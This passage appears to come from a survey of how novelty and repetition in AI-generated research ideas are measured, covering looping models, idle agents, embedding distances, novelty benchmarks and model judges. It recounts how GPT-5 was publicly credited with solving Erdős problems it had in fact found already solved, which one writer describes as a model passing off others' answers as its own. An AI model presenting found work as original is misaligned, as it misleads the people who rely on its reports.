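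In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) let two models talk to each other without a task. They used the base versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. One model continued a seed sentence with up to 50 tokens, the other continued that text, and so on for 25 turns. The researchers judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into a loop. One that began with train stations at night ended in a long list of local places the speaker likes to go to, including the grocery store, the pharmacy and the post office.

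To detect loops automatically, they compared each output with the one before it in several ways. One was the Jaccard distance, which compares the sets of words A and B in two texts:

J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The zone sentence and output 1 contain 17 distinct words in total and share only "the", "into", "and" and "each", so their Jaccard distance is 0.76. This measure rates them as very different, although they mean the same thing. The researchers also calculated a distance from BLEU, a score for overlapping phrases that originated in machine translation. The program reported a loop when a distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. Cosine distance between embeddings gave the clearest signal, though the researchers had to set the cutoffs using conversations they had labelled by hand.

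The set-up made loops likely, since each model saw only the other's last few dozen words. The rate of 35 in 50 is therefore weak evidence about systems that keep a database of earlier ideas, or about newer models.

Loops in meaning can begin before loops in wording. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped sentences from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, into 200 clusters based on the model's internal activity for each sentence. Before the model started repeating itself word for word, its sentences were already cycling through the same few clusters in different words. A program that checks only for repeated phrases will therefore detect such a loop late. Reading a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, but comparing the embeddings of successive sentences might give a similar early warning.

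Some models loop far more often than others. Duan and colleagues built 700 problems to provoke loops, including long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, compared with 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, both in thinking mode. The Gemini and Claude models didn't loop at all on two ordinary benchmarks, so verbatim loops were already rare in the stronger models of 2025.

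### Agents left without a task

Two studies looked at what models do when they have to find their own work, as a daydreaming loop does. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables or proposals for a city budget. Each folder contained problems that an agent could find and fix. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several small open ones. Some of the 2,400 runs began with an open instruction such as "Do what you want", and others with the explicit task of summarising the files. Each run lasted up to 50 turns.

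Across all of them, agents spent 84.1% of turns exploring the folder and 27.3% re-reading files. Only 18.7% of the open-ended runs produced a document or a task of the agent's own choosing, compared with 86.0% of the runs with an explicit task. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories.

The comparison would still have been misleading if it had counted documents instead of repetition. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, more than any other model, but in most of the runs where it wrote files, the files contained only boilerplate. Kozachek and Srivastava established this by checking the files against the records.

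In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory that persisted between cycles and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs the agent set itself a project, in four it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in every run.

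One of o3's runs is a good example of progress, because each cycle left something the next could use. The agent started by reading about ant colonies, whose scent trails have inspired search algorithms. It then proposed a negative scent that marks bad routes, wrote out the algorithm, analysed a small case and drafted a program. In the last cycle it stepped through the program by hand and found four bugs. The agent had no way to run code, so it remained unclear whether the algorithm was new or any good.

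To detect repetition, Szeider's system also compared the agent's reflections across cycles and sent a warning when their cosine similarity exceeded 70%, and a stronger one above 80%. Warnings were rare within ten cycles. The agents may have seldom repeated themselves, or those in the philosophical runs may have kept rewording the same thoughts. The warnings alone cannot show which, for the same reason that lexical novelty cannot.

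### When going back is useful

Repetition measures can also lead to the opposite error, where useful work gets a low score. Javaji and colleagues report one of their lowest lexical novelty scores for Llama-3.1-8B on difficult maths problems, when it was told to elaborate on each step. By turn 12, only 1% of its phrases were new. Yet this instruction helped most, and by the last turn Llama had 82% of the answers right. Across all the instructions, its accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5%.

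The 82% is hard to believe because it is very high for such a small model on olympiad problems, higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 76%, and the grader was another language model. Still, Claude's average accuracy also rose over the twelve turns, from 32.4% to 45.2%, so the improvement is more credible than its reported size. Someone who stopped these runs for being repetitive would have lost correct answers.

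Repetition can also accompany a wrong answer. On one problem, Claude found the right answer at turn 3 and kept it until turn 6, then switched to a wrong one and defended it until turn 12. Its text was repetitive in both stretches. Marjanović and colleagues similarly allow that some rumination may help DeepSeek-R1 check an answer, though too much wastes computation and sometimes lowers accuracy.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reconstructed the history of eight real projects from what the researchers on them had written or confirmed. It recorded each change to an idea together with the result or paper that prompted it, and found that researchers often returned to material they had already read. One project aimed to turn tables into text after training on only a few hundred examples. It started from a paper on a network that switches between generating words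 and copying them from the table. The first experiments suggested that copying was easy to learn from so few examples but generating fluent language was not. The researchers later re-read the paper with this result in mind and saw that they could replace the part that generates words with a model that had already learned the language.

The second reading was productive because of a new result and a new question, but a repetition count would record only that the paper came up twice. This suggests that a better test would record, for every change to an idea, what new evidence prompted it and which part of the idea it altered. Output 2 fails this test because nothing prompted its modules and they don't change any route. The traffic version would pass if the loop had found that its zones failed on busy days. A program or a person must be able to look up the evidence, since a generator can invent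 reasons as easily as modules. Eight projects, all with authors who had explained their steps, can't show how often re-reading is unproductive.

### Counting the distinct ideas in a set

Suppose the owner has ten thousand paragraphs after the night's run and wants to know how many different ideas they contain. The usual method is duplicate merging. A program computes an embedding for every idea, goes through them in order, and counts an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier one exceeds a threshold. With the invented embeddings above, output 1 has a similarity of 0.96 to the zone sentence and output 2 has 0.93, so at a threshold of 0.8 both are duplicates and the three texts count as one idea.

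The best-known result of this kind comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), who in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* had a language-model agent generate 4,000 short research ideas for each topic and merged duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling, and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off.

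A simple model explains the shape of that curve. If a generator draws at random from K equally likely ideas, the expected number of distinct ones after n draws is approximately

D(n) ≈ K(1 − e^(−n/K))

With K = 200, the first 200 draws give about 126 distinct ideas, the first 1,000 give about 199, and the next 3,000 add almost none. Real generators produce some ideas more often than others, so rarer ideas keep appearing for longer. The curve helps in deciding when to stop generating more output and change the procedure.

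The plateau is not a fixed property of language models. *Nova* (2024) describes a system that, in each round, plans a literature search for papers likely to make its ideas more novel and diverse. It produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as the same method without the planning. The plateau may therefore have been partly due to the limited material the model had to work with.

The count is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the threshold, and 0.8 in one embedding model is not equivalent to 0.8 in another. It can even depend on the order of the ideas. For example, three ideas might have embeddings that point at 0, 35 and 70 degrees. Neighbouring ideas then have a similarity of 0.82, but the outer two have only 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, if the ideas arrive in order of angle, the program marks the second as a duplicate of the first and the third as a duplicate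 of the second, so it counts one idea, but it counts two if the middle idea arrives last.

The size of the set also matters, because each new idea has to differ from every earlier one. As the set grows, a good idea is more likely to fall just inside the similarity threshold of a loosely related one and be counted as a duplicate. This could explain part of the flattening that Si and colleagues saw. It seems unlikely to account for the whole drop from 4,000 to 200, but the only way to be sure is to read a sample of the merged pairs.

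Padding causes the reverse problem. Suppose output 2 also included a dashboard and a governance board, and this moved its embedding to (1, 2, 2). Its similarity to the zone sentence would fall to 0.73, and the program would count it as a new idea, even though the vans would follow the same routes.

### Mean pairwise distance

A measure that needs no threshold is the average distance between all pairs of ideas. For n ideas it is

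B = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between ideas i and j, and the sum covers each pair once. For the zone sentence and outputs 1 and 2, the distances are 0.04, 0.07 and 0.07, so B is 0.06. With the padded version of output 2, B rises to 0.21. The set appears more than three times as diverse without containing any new idea.

A high average pairwise distance, B, does not mean that a set contains many distinct ideas. If a set has 50 copies of one idea and 50 copies of another at distance 1 from it, about half of all pairs contain one copy of each. B is then 0.51, even though the set has only two distinct ideas. It therefore makes sense to report the number of distinct ideas along with B.

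### 219,655 ideas from research agents

The largest study to use this measure is Tang and Yang's *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026). They gave AI research agents sets of five related papers from 155 research areas in 12 fields and asked for a new research idea based on each set. They used four published agent designs (AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory and Co-Scientist) and a single-prompt baseline. Each ran on five models: Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes-4-14B, Qwen3-35B-A3B and GPT-5.4. All but the baseline could search for more papers. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

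Before making any comparisons, Tang and Yang had Gemma extract the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, then computed embeddings only from these extracts. This is sensible because it removes much of the difference in style and some of the padding.

They compared the ideas with human papers in four ways:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (mean pairwise distance within an area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
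| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The breadth comparison used the starting papers themselves as the human papers. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than these papers. They were less spread out in 11 of the 12 fields, with no significant difference in mathematics. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, had the narrowest range of ideas, with a breadth of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers.

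The gap is consistent but small, and some of it may come from the task. An idea that blends five papers will tend to lie between them, so a set of such ideas will tend to be less spread out than the papers themselves. A fairer test would give human researchers the same five papers and the same request.

Distance from the starting papers is measured from their centroid, the average of their five embeddings rescaled to length 1. Here the agents were compared with later human papers that cited at least one of the five. That is a much looser connection than the agents had, since a paper may cite another only for a minor detail, so the human papers would lie further away even if their authors were no more adventurous. The differences between the agent designs are more informative because all had the same task. The baseline, which could not search, stayed closest to its starting papers, at 0.265,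 and Agent Laboratory went furthest, at 0.382.

Agent Laboratory also had the lowest breadth of the five designs, at 0.541. Its ideas moved far from where they started but ended up relatively close to one another, so high drift doesn't guarantee a diverse set of ideas. The cause may be its prompt, which calls for details of machine learning models and datasets whatever the field.

The data can't support what the last two measures are meant to show. For the keyword measure, Tang and Yang took the 10% most frequent keywords in each field's papers from the following year and calculated how many appeared in the pooled ideas. Coverage can only rise as the pool grows, which probably explains why both figures are so low for GPT-5.4's small share of the runs, at 7.3% for its ideas and 14.2% for the human papers. The measure also favors popular topics, so a brilliant idea that nobody else pursued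 the next year would not raise coverage.

New ideas have no citations, so an AI idea's citation score is the average score of the 20 most similar human papers. A paper with c citations scores log(1 + c) minus the average of that value for other papers from its area and year. When Tang and Yang tested this method on human papers, the correlation between a paper's own score and its neighbours' score was only 0.155. According to their main text, the human papers were scored on their own citations, so the human and AI scores don't measure quite the same thing. The overall AI score of 0.387 is also lower than the score for each of the five agent designs (0.411 to 0.427), which is hard to reconcile with its being their average. GPT-5.4's ideas scored about the same as the human papers. This part of the study is weak evidence that the AI ideas were less promising.

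Only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs used GPT-5.4, all with starting papers from 2022, and the other four models are small. The study therefore describes small open models much better than it describes the leading models of late 2026.

Tang and Yang also found that only 10.5% of the agents' ideas had a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a method absent from them. From one set of papers on learning from graphs, Gemma produced PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN, AdaptiveWalk-GNN and GraphMamba under the five designs. Most of these recombine random walks and polynomial operations, which both appear in the starting papers' titles or methods.

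Keeping the question is not a fault in itself, because output 5 of the route-planner example also answers an old question with a new method. But 90.4% is a generous figure, because a method counted as new if none of five papers contained it, even though another paper may have.

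## Measuring distance from earlier work

If Tang and Yang had checked fifty thousand papers instead of five, fewer methods would have counted as new, although the ideas would have been the same. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, make it their first principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. A novelty score therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which earlier papers were used for comparison.

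### Three pools

A comparison pool can include the answers language models commonly give to the same request, along with the published literature and the generator's own past output. An idea may be missing from the loop's database even though any other model would suggest it first.

Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, show how much the choice matters. They gave five models 81 design briefs, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online, in several variants and with 25 different prompts. An idea x received as its score the cosine distance to the nearest item p in the pool P:

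N(x) = min d(x, p), over all p in P

The pool for the score called novelty held the answers to two plain prompts on the unaltered brief. The pool for rarity held everything the model produced for the same brief under all 25 prompts.

| Model | Ideas per prompt | Novelty | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.35 | 0.556 | 0.294 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.87 | 0.509 | 0.226 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 20.16 | 0.481 | 0.273 |
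| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.43 | 0.463 | 0.238 |
| GPT-4o | 12.91 | 0.428 | 0.206 |

With the larger pool, every score falls by roughly half, and Qwen drops from second place to fourth. The comparison between models is also questionable, because Carichon and colleagues seem to have measured each model against its own answers. Llama gave the fewest answers, so each of its ideas had fewer others to resemble. When they pooled the answers of all five models, the ideas were much alike, with a strong emphasis on digital technology.

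Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, built their pool from other models' answers from the start. They asked 14 models to plan pictures for 400 briefs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged two models' plans at a time against a list of clichés drawn from all the other models' answers to that brief, so neither candidate could influence the list. An hourglass, for example, would be a typical cliché for a brief about time pressure. The judge agreed with the human majority 20.9 percentage points more often when it used these lists than when it used generic criteria. Kimi K2.6 came first for novelty and GPT-5.4 for usefulness, while Grok 4.3 was well above average in usefulness and slightly below average in novelty.

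A single distance also hides what is new about a text. *GENIE* (2026) describes a measure that asks the same questions of every text in the pool and compares the answers. For a feature f, such as a story's plot, the score is

G(x, f) = (1 / (|Q|·|P|)) Σ (1 − s)

Here Q is the set of questions about f, s is the similarity between x's answer and a pool text's answer to the same question, and the sum covers every question and every pool text. The pool held 3,404 stories by 21 models. Retelling a story from another perspective raised its GENIE score for perspective from 0.37 to 0.80, but raised its average cosine distance only from 0.32 to 0.37. Paraphrasing a story changed the cosine distance about twice as much as giving it a new plot did (0.45 against 0.22, relative to the usual spread of scores). The same approach might work for research ideas, with questions such as "What decides the order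 of the stops?", but the evidence so far covers only stories.

### Crowded fields and empty ones

A distance of 0.2 from the nearest paper may be a lot in a field where thousands of people publish variations on one theme, and very little in a field with few papers. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, propose relative neighbour density to correct for this. It starts from the average distance between a text v and its Q nearest papers:

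ND(v) = (1/Q) Σ d(v, vₖ), for k = 1 to Q

A program calculates ND for the idea and for each of the P papers nearest to it. The score is the percentage of those papers whose ND is no larger than the idea's:

RND = 100 × (number of neighbours with ND ≤ ND of the idea) / P

Wang and colleagues set P to 100 and Q to 50. Suppose an idea has an ND of 0.20. If 95 of its 100 neighbours have an ND of 0.20 or less, the idea is unusually isolated for its surroundings and scores 95. In a sparser field, perhaps only 30 neighbours would have an ND that low, and an idea with the same ND would score 30.

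They tested the measure on papers that were clearly new and papers that were clearly not. The new ones were 80 papers from the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference whose novelty the chairs had praised, and 66 recent articles from *Nature Medicine*. The others were the 99 most cited older papers from each venue. The table shows the probability that a new paper scores higher than an old one, so 0.5 is chance. In the mixed test, the new papers came from medicine and the old ones from machine learning.

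| Measure | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative neighbour density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Mean distance to the five nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ten retrieved papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

Within machine learning, plain distance did slightly better than the more elaborate measure. In the mixed test, plain distance did worse than chance, presumably because medical papers lie closer together regardless of their merits.

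However, the test can miss ideas taken from forgotten papers. Famous papers have many close neighbours because so many people followed them, so a measure of crowding will classify their ideas as old. An idea from a forgotten paper may still have few neighbours. Even an exact copy of that paper would barely lower the score, because one neighbour at distance 0 reduces an average over 50 by little more than 2%.

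### One claim at a time

These distances treat a whole text as a single point. The metric in *NovAScore* (2024) compares smaller pieces. A language model splits a document into units that each convey one message, and checks each unit against a bank of units from earlier documents. Units that also appear in the document's summary count as more important. In a simple version, the total is

S = Σ wᵢnᵢ / Σ wᵢ

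where nᵢ is 1 if unit i is new and 0 if it is not, and wᵢ is its weight.

Output 2 of the route-planner example shows why the weights matter. It has four units: the zones, the zone-health monitor, the coordination layer and the feedback module. The loop's database contains only the zones. With equal weights, output 2 scores 0.75, which is far too high for rumination. If only the zones carry weight, it scores 0. But a summary of output 2 could easily mention the other three units, so the protection against padding depends on how well a model summarises.

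### Searching first, then reading

No language model can read the whole literature for every idea, so a search has to pick out a few papers first. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built an Idea Novelty Checker that works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes keywords and possible titles for the idea. The program searches Semantic Scholar with these and with the full text of the idea.
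2. The program keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are most similar to the idea's.
3. GPT-4o ranks them by how closely they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application, and the program keeps ten.
4. GPT-4o reads the idea and the ten papers, along with 15 examples that experts had labelled, and decides whether the idea is novel.

An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a unique way, or applies them in a new field. This test is generous enough that the musical keys of output 4 pass easily, since no paper contains that mechanism.

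The checker agreed with experts about 13% more often than earlier systems did. But the experts were two of the paper's authors, and the test set had only 32 ideas. The comparison with two earlier systems also gave every prompt the same ten papers, so it tested how well the model read the papers but did not test how well the search found them. Shahid and colleagues also point out that an earlier system, the AI Scientist, counts an idea as novel by default if its model reaches no verdict before the search ends. That system had accepted micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as a new idea.

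*OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that combines searching with the claim-by-claim approach. The system extracts a paper's contributions, searches for related work, compares each contribution with the papers it finds, and quotes a passage as evidence for each overlap. Its developers ran it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A reader can check a reported overlap within minutes, but has nothing to check if the search missed an overlap.

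### Three axioms for a novelty score

Nobody has a list of the true novelty of papers to test these methods against. Liu and Zhai get round this by scoring the same paper against two versions of its pool and checking only whether the score moves in the right direction. Their benchmark has three axioms, each with several tests, which they call probes:

- **Redundancy.** The score must fall when the pool covers more of the paper's content. The probes add an exact copy or a paraphrase of the paper to the pool. Others split the paper into about seven claims and plant some or all of them in other papers, either one claim per paper or all in the same one.
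- **Relevance.** The score must rise when the pool becomes less relevant. The probes swap the pool for one from a neighbouring or a distant field, remove the papers that the paper cites, or keep only those.
- **Temporality.** The score must fall when the pool moves later in time. The probes compare four equally large groups of earlier papers, from oldest to newest, and then a group of papers that came out after the paper itself.

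The tests used 100 papers from each of ten topics in AI research, with pools of roughly 1,200 to 1,900 papers. Eight of the ten systems produce a score. Three of these are minimum distance, relative neighbour density and NovAScore. A fourth, SemNovel, measures distances on a two-dimensional map of embeddings, and a fifth computes an outlier score from titles alone. In RAG-Novelty, a model rates a paper after seeing the average similarity and date of related papers. The other two are the AI Scientist's judge and AutoResearchClaw's word-overlap check. The table gives the percentage of papers whose score moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure, and random movement would pass about half the time.

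| System | Copy added | Paraphrase added | A quarter of the claims planted | Distant field | Cited papers removed | Later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 100 | 99 | 66 | 100 | 59 | 42 |
| Relative neighbour density | 99 | 97 | 53 | 99 | 79 | 36 |
| SemNovel | 43 | 40 | 51 | 5 | 43 | 54 |
| Title outlier score | 52 | 50 | – | 65 | 45 | 50 |
| NovAScore | 73 | 49 | 43 | 46 | 38 | 31 |
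| AI Scientist judge | 70 | 73 | 50 | 89 | 64 | 40 |
| RAG-Novelty | 28 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 23 | 17 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 100 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The two simplest embedding measures caught nearly all copies and paraphrases, and did better at this than the systems that used a language model. Those systems ran on small models, though: NovAScore on GPT-5-nano, the AI Scientist judge on GPT-4o-mini and RAG-Novelty on GPT-5-mini. SemNovel failed with distant fields because it redrew its map for every pool. With a fixed map, it passed that probe for 99% to 100% of papers.

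### Ideas scattered over several papers

The embedding measures did much worse when the earlier work was spread across several places. Even after Liu and Zhai planted every claim of a paper somewhere in the pool, the average minimum distance fell only from 0.230 to 0.206. NovAScore, which should handle this case well, fell from 0.642 to 0.593.

The nearest paper is a poor guide here. Suppose an idea has the embedding (1, 1, 1) and three papers each contain one of its parts, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only the combination is new, but the idea is at a distance of 0.42 from each paper, so no single paper is close. A combination can still be a real contribution, and the axiom allows for that, since it only requires the score to be lower than it would be if the parts were unknown.

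OpenNovelty did far better. Running on GPT-5-mini with 100 papers from two of the topics, it traced all the exact copies, 96% to 100% of the paraphrases and 76% to 78% of the scattered claims to the right source. It raised no false alarms in 99 runs with nothing planted. Automatic checks can therefore detect scattered ideas, but this one uses about half a million tokens per paper.

The tenth system was the pairwise tournament of Si and colleagues, in which a model repeatedly picks the better of two proposals. Adding a copy of a paper to the tournament usually lowered that paper's rank, but adding an unrelated paper lowered it about as often. The model's task is to pick the proposal that a conference accepted, so there is little reason to expect the tournament to detect redundancy.

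No system reliably scored a paper lower against later work, which should have absorbed its ideas. The later papers came out a median of 232 days after the original, which may have been too soon for them to absorb much. However, the systems did no better when the later group included a paper that cited the original. Minimum distance was slightly higher for later papers than for the most recent earlier ones, and Liu and Zhai suspect that this measure reflects the language of a period more than the ideas.

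They also found 197 cases in ICLR reviews where a reviewer had named a particular earlier paper as a reason to doubt a submission's novelty. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the minimum distance in only 25% of cases. In the rest, the score didn't change because another paper was closer. The named paper typically ranked eighth among the submission's neighbours. Liu and Zhai estimate that averaging over the 20 or so nearest papers would have included it in more than half the cases.

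These conditions were easy because the pools were small and the test doesn't account for the size of the change. Liu and Zhai call their axioms necessary but not sufficient, so a system could pass every probe and still measure novelty poorly.

### Reviewers' novelty scores follow quality

A more familiar test of a metric is to compare it with human ratings. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked its reviewers to rate each paper's technical and empirical novelty. For each kind of novelty, Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and the 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed. Seven of the eight scoring systems had correlations of 0.2 or less with the reviewers' ratings. RAG-Novelty reached 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty.

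This result is unimpressive because RAG-Novelty also missed most of the exact copies. When Liu and Zhai replaced its information about related papers with the information for another paper chosen at random, the correlation for technical novelty was still 0.68. The model was apparently judging from the title and abstract whether the paper was good. That worked because the novelty ratings closely matched the conference's decisions. The conference accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high technical novelty and only one of the 100 with low technical novelty.

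Liu and Zhai add that the correlation disappears among accepted papers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all but one of those papers came from the high group, which left little variation to explain. The figures do show that a metric can agree with reviewers without measuring novelty. They don't show that reviewers ignore novelty, since a paper may be rejected for lacking it.

### Research proposals with a hidden source

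People also find more earlier work when they look for it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were copied and to search for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using Si and colleagues' method, four example proposals from Si and colleagues' study, and ten papers by the AI Scientist.

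The experts matched seven documents step by step to one or two existing papers. In five more, a significant part of the method came from two or three papers. The source papers' authors confirmed all 12 cases, which made up 24% of the documents. The share was 36% with the cases where the authors could not be reached.

One of Si and colleagues' examples was a proposal to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper had described the same method with a "weighted adjacency matrix", and every other part matched. The expert reviewers in the original study had not noticed, probably because their job was to rate the proposal, not look for its source.

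The experts' instructions may have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the people who wrote the source paper lowered the similarity score by two or more points out of five, though the 24% already accounts for this. More seriously, Gupta and Pruthi didn't test human proposals in the same way, so their study can't show whether people borrow less than AI does.

Automatic checks did poorly. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether a checker could recognise them:

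| Checker | Cases detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, searching Semantic Scholar | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching Semantic Scholar | 51.3% |
| OpenScholar (search over 45 million papers) | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin (commercial plagiarism detector) | 0 of 36 |

The models usually recognised the match once they had the right paper, so the main difficulty was finding that paper. This also explains why Liu and Zhai's simple distances did so well with paraphrases. Their pools were small, the source was always in them, and the program compared the paper with every item. These checkers used models from 2024, and newer models may search much better.

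### Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open questions in decades of papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems.

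The mistake was about the pool, because "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had presented answers from the internet as its own. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the mathematicians who ran the search, instead list the ten solutions in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) as previously published work that they located with GPT-5, along with partial progress on ten other problems. Finding the solutions was useful, because mathematicians had been wasting effort on questions that someone had already answered. It also suggests that a newer model can be good at the kind of search on which Gupta and Pruthi's checkers failed.

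The same thing soon happened with a proof that a model had actually written. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977.

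In early January, the pair got a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody found an earlier one. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported answers to 13 of 700 problems listed as open. Quanta Magazine counts four of these answers as new and nine as forgotten solutions, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five as new and eight as forgotten.

*From Solvers to Research* also tallies a public record of AI work on Erdős problems up to June 2026. About 30% of the results that AI produced largely alone, and without known literature to build on, turned out to have comparable earlier work. The true share may be higher, because someone may yet find earlier work for the others. But most have no known precedent so far, and some of these are clearly important. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which most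 mathematicians had believed.

### Why distance rewards nonsense

In all these cases, the danger was that an old idea would pass as new. Distance also fails in another way, which outputs 3 and 4 of the route-planner example show. The distances below are invented, like the outputs:

| Output | Distance from the loop's database | Distance from the literature | Effect on the route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
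| 3 (merge trips by distance saved) | 0.64 | 0.04 | Works |
| 4 (musical keys for stops) | 0.90 | 0.80 | None |
| 5 (new pruning test) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 25 minutes instead of 40 |

Output 4 is the most distant from both pools. Any cutoff that admits output 5 also admits output 4, and a loop that kept its most distant idea each night would keep the one about musical keys. A larger pool wouldn't help much, because people rarely publish schemes that have no prospect of working. Nonsense therefore has few close matches in the literature, while a sensible proposal about delivery vans will resemble others already published.

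The same problem occurs in real data. The developers of GENIE had to remove incoherent stories before scoring because these can look extremely novel. In Carichon and colleagues' study, Llama had the highest novelty and rarity scores. It also produced a few outputs so strange that its mean perplexity was 1,803, compared with a median of 70, but the researchers doubt that these outliers explain its lead.

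Conversely, a novelty filter would discard output 3, although the company could use it. A small distance is still informative because it comes with the name of an earlier paper that someone can read. Here, that paper might even explain how to build what output 3 describes.

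## Asking another model or a human expert

Measuring how far an idea is from earlier work can't show that musical keys won't speed up a route planner, or that merging trips would help the company. Research groups often ask a second language model, and sometimes a person, to judge whether an idea would work.

### One idea at a time, or two

Pointwise judging, which marks each idea alone, takes ten thousand calls for ten thousand paragraphs. Its weakness is that some judges are more generous than others, so a rule such as "keep everything above 7" selects different ideas depending on the judge. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 mark the quality of the same 900 research ideas from 1 to 10. Agreement between their marks was 0.196, where 1 is perfect agreement,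 and rose to 0.549 after correcting for some judges giving higher marks throughout.

In pairwise judging, generosity doesn't matter. To turn many choices between two ideas into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each idea i a strength sᵢ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If two strengths differ by 1, the stronger idea should win 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95%. A program calculates the strengths that best fit the recorded choices. Comparing every pair among ten thousand ideas would take almost 50 million choices, so a tournament pairs ideas with similar records, which takes 5,000 choices per round. Extra rounds average out random errors but not a steady bias, so a judge that favors long proposals will still rank them too high.

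### How independent a second model is

A separate judge can know much the same things as the model that generated the ideas, even if that model has no control over it. D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, made small models ignorant of a topic such as dental hygiene and then asked them for ideas about it. One suggested a "tongue stone" that cleans the teeth as the tongue pushes it around, while an ordinary model of the same size tended to suggest ideas such as a Bluetooth toothbrush. To compare the novelty of the ideas, the team used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, partly because it came from a different model family and so avoided the bias that models sometimes show toward their own family's output.

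Using a judge model from a different developer doesn't make it independent of the text that most developers train on. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected scientific hypotheses from 26 models and found no sign that models from the same company produced more similar ideas than models from different companies. They suspect that training data and methods have largely converged. Switching developers helps somewhat, but not when neither company's model was trained on the relevant paper.

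### Six judges and the wording of a question

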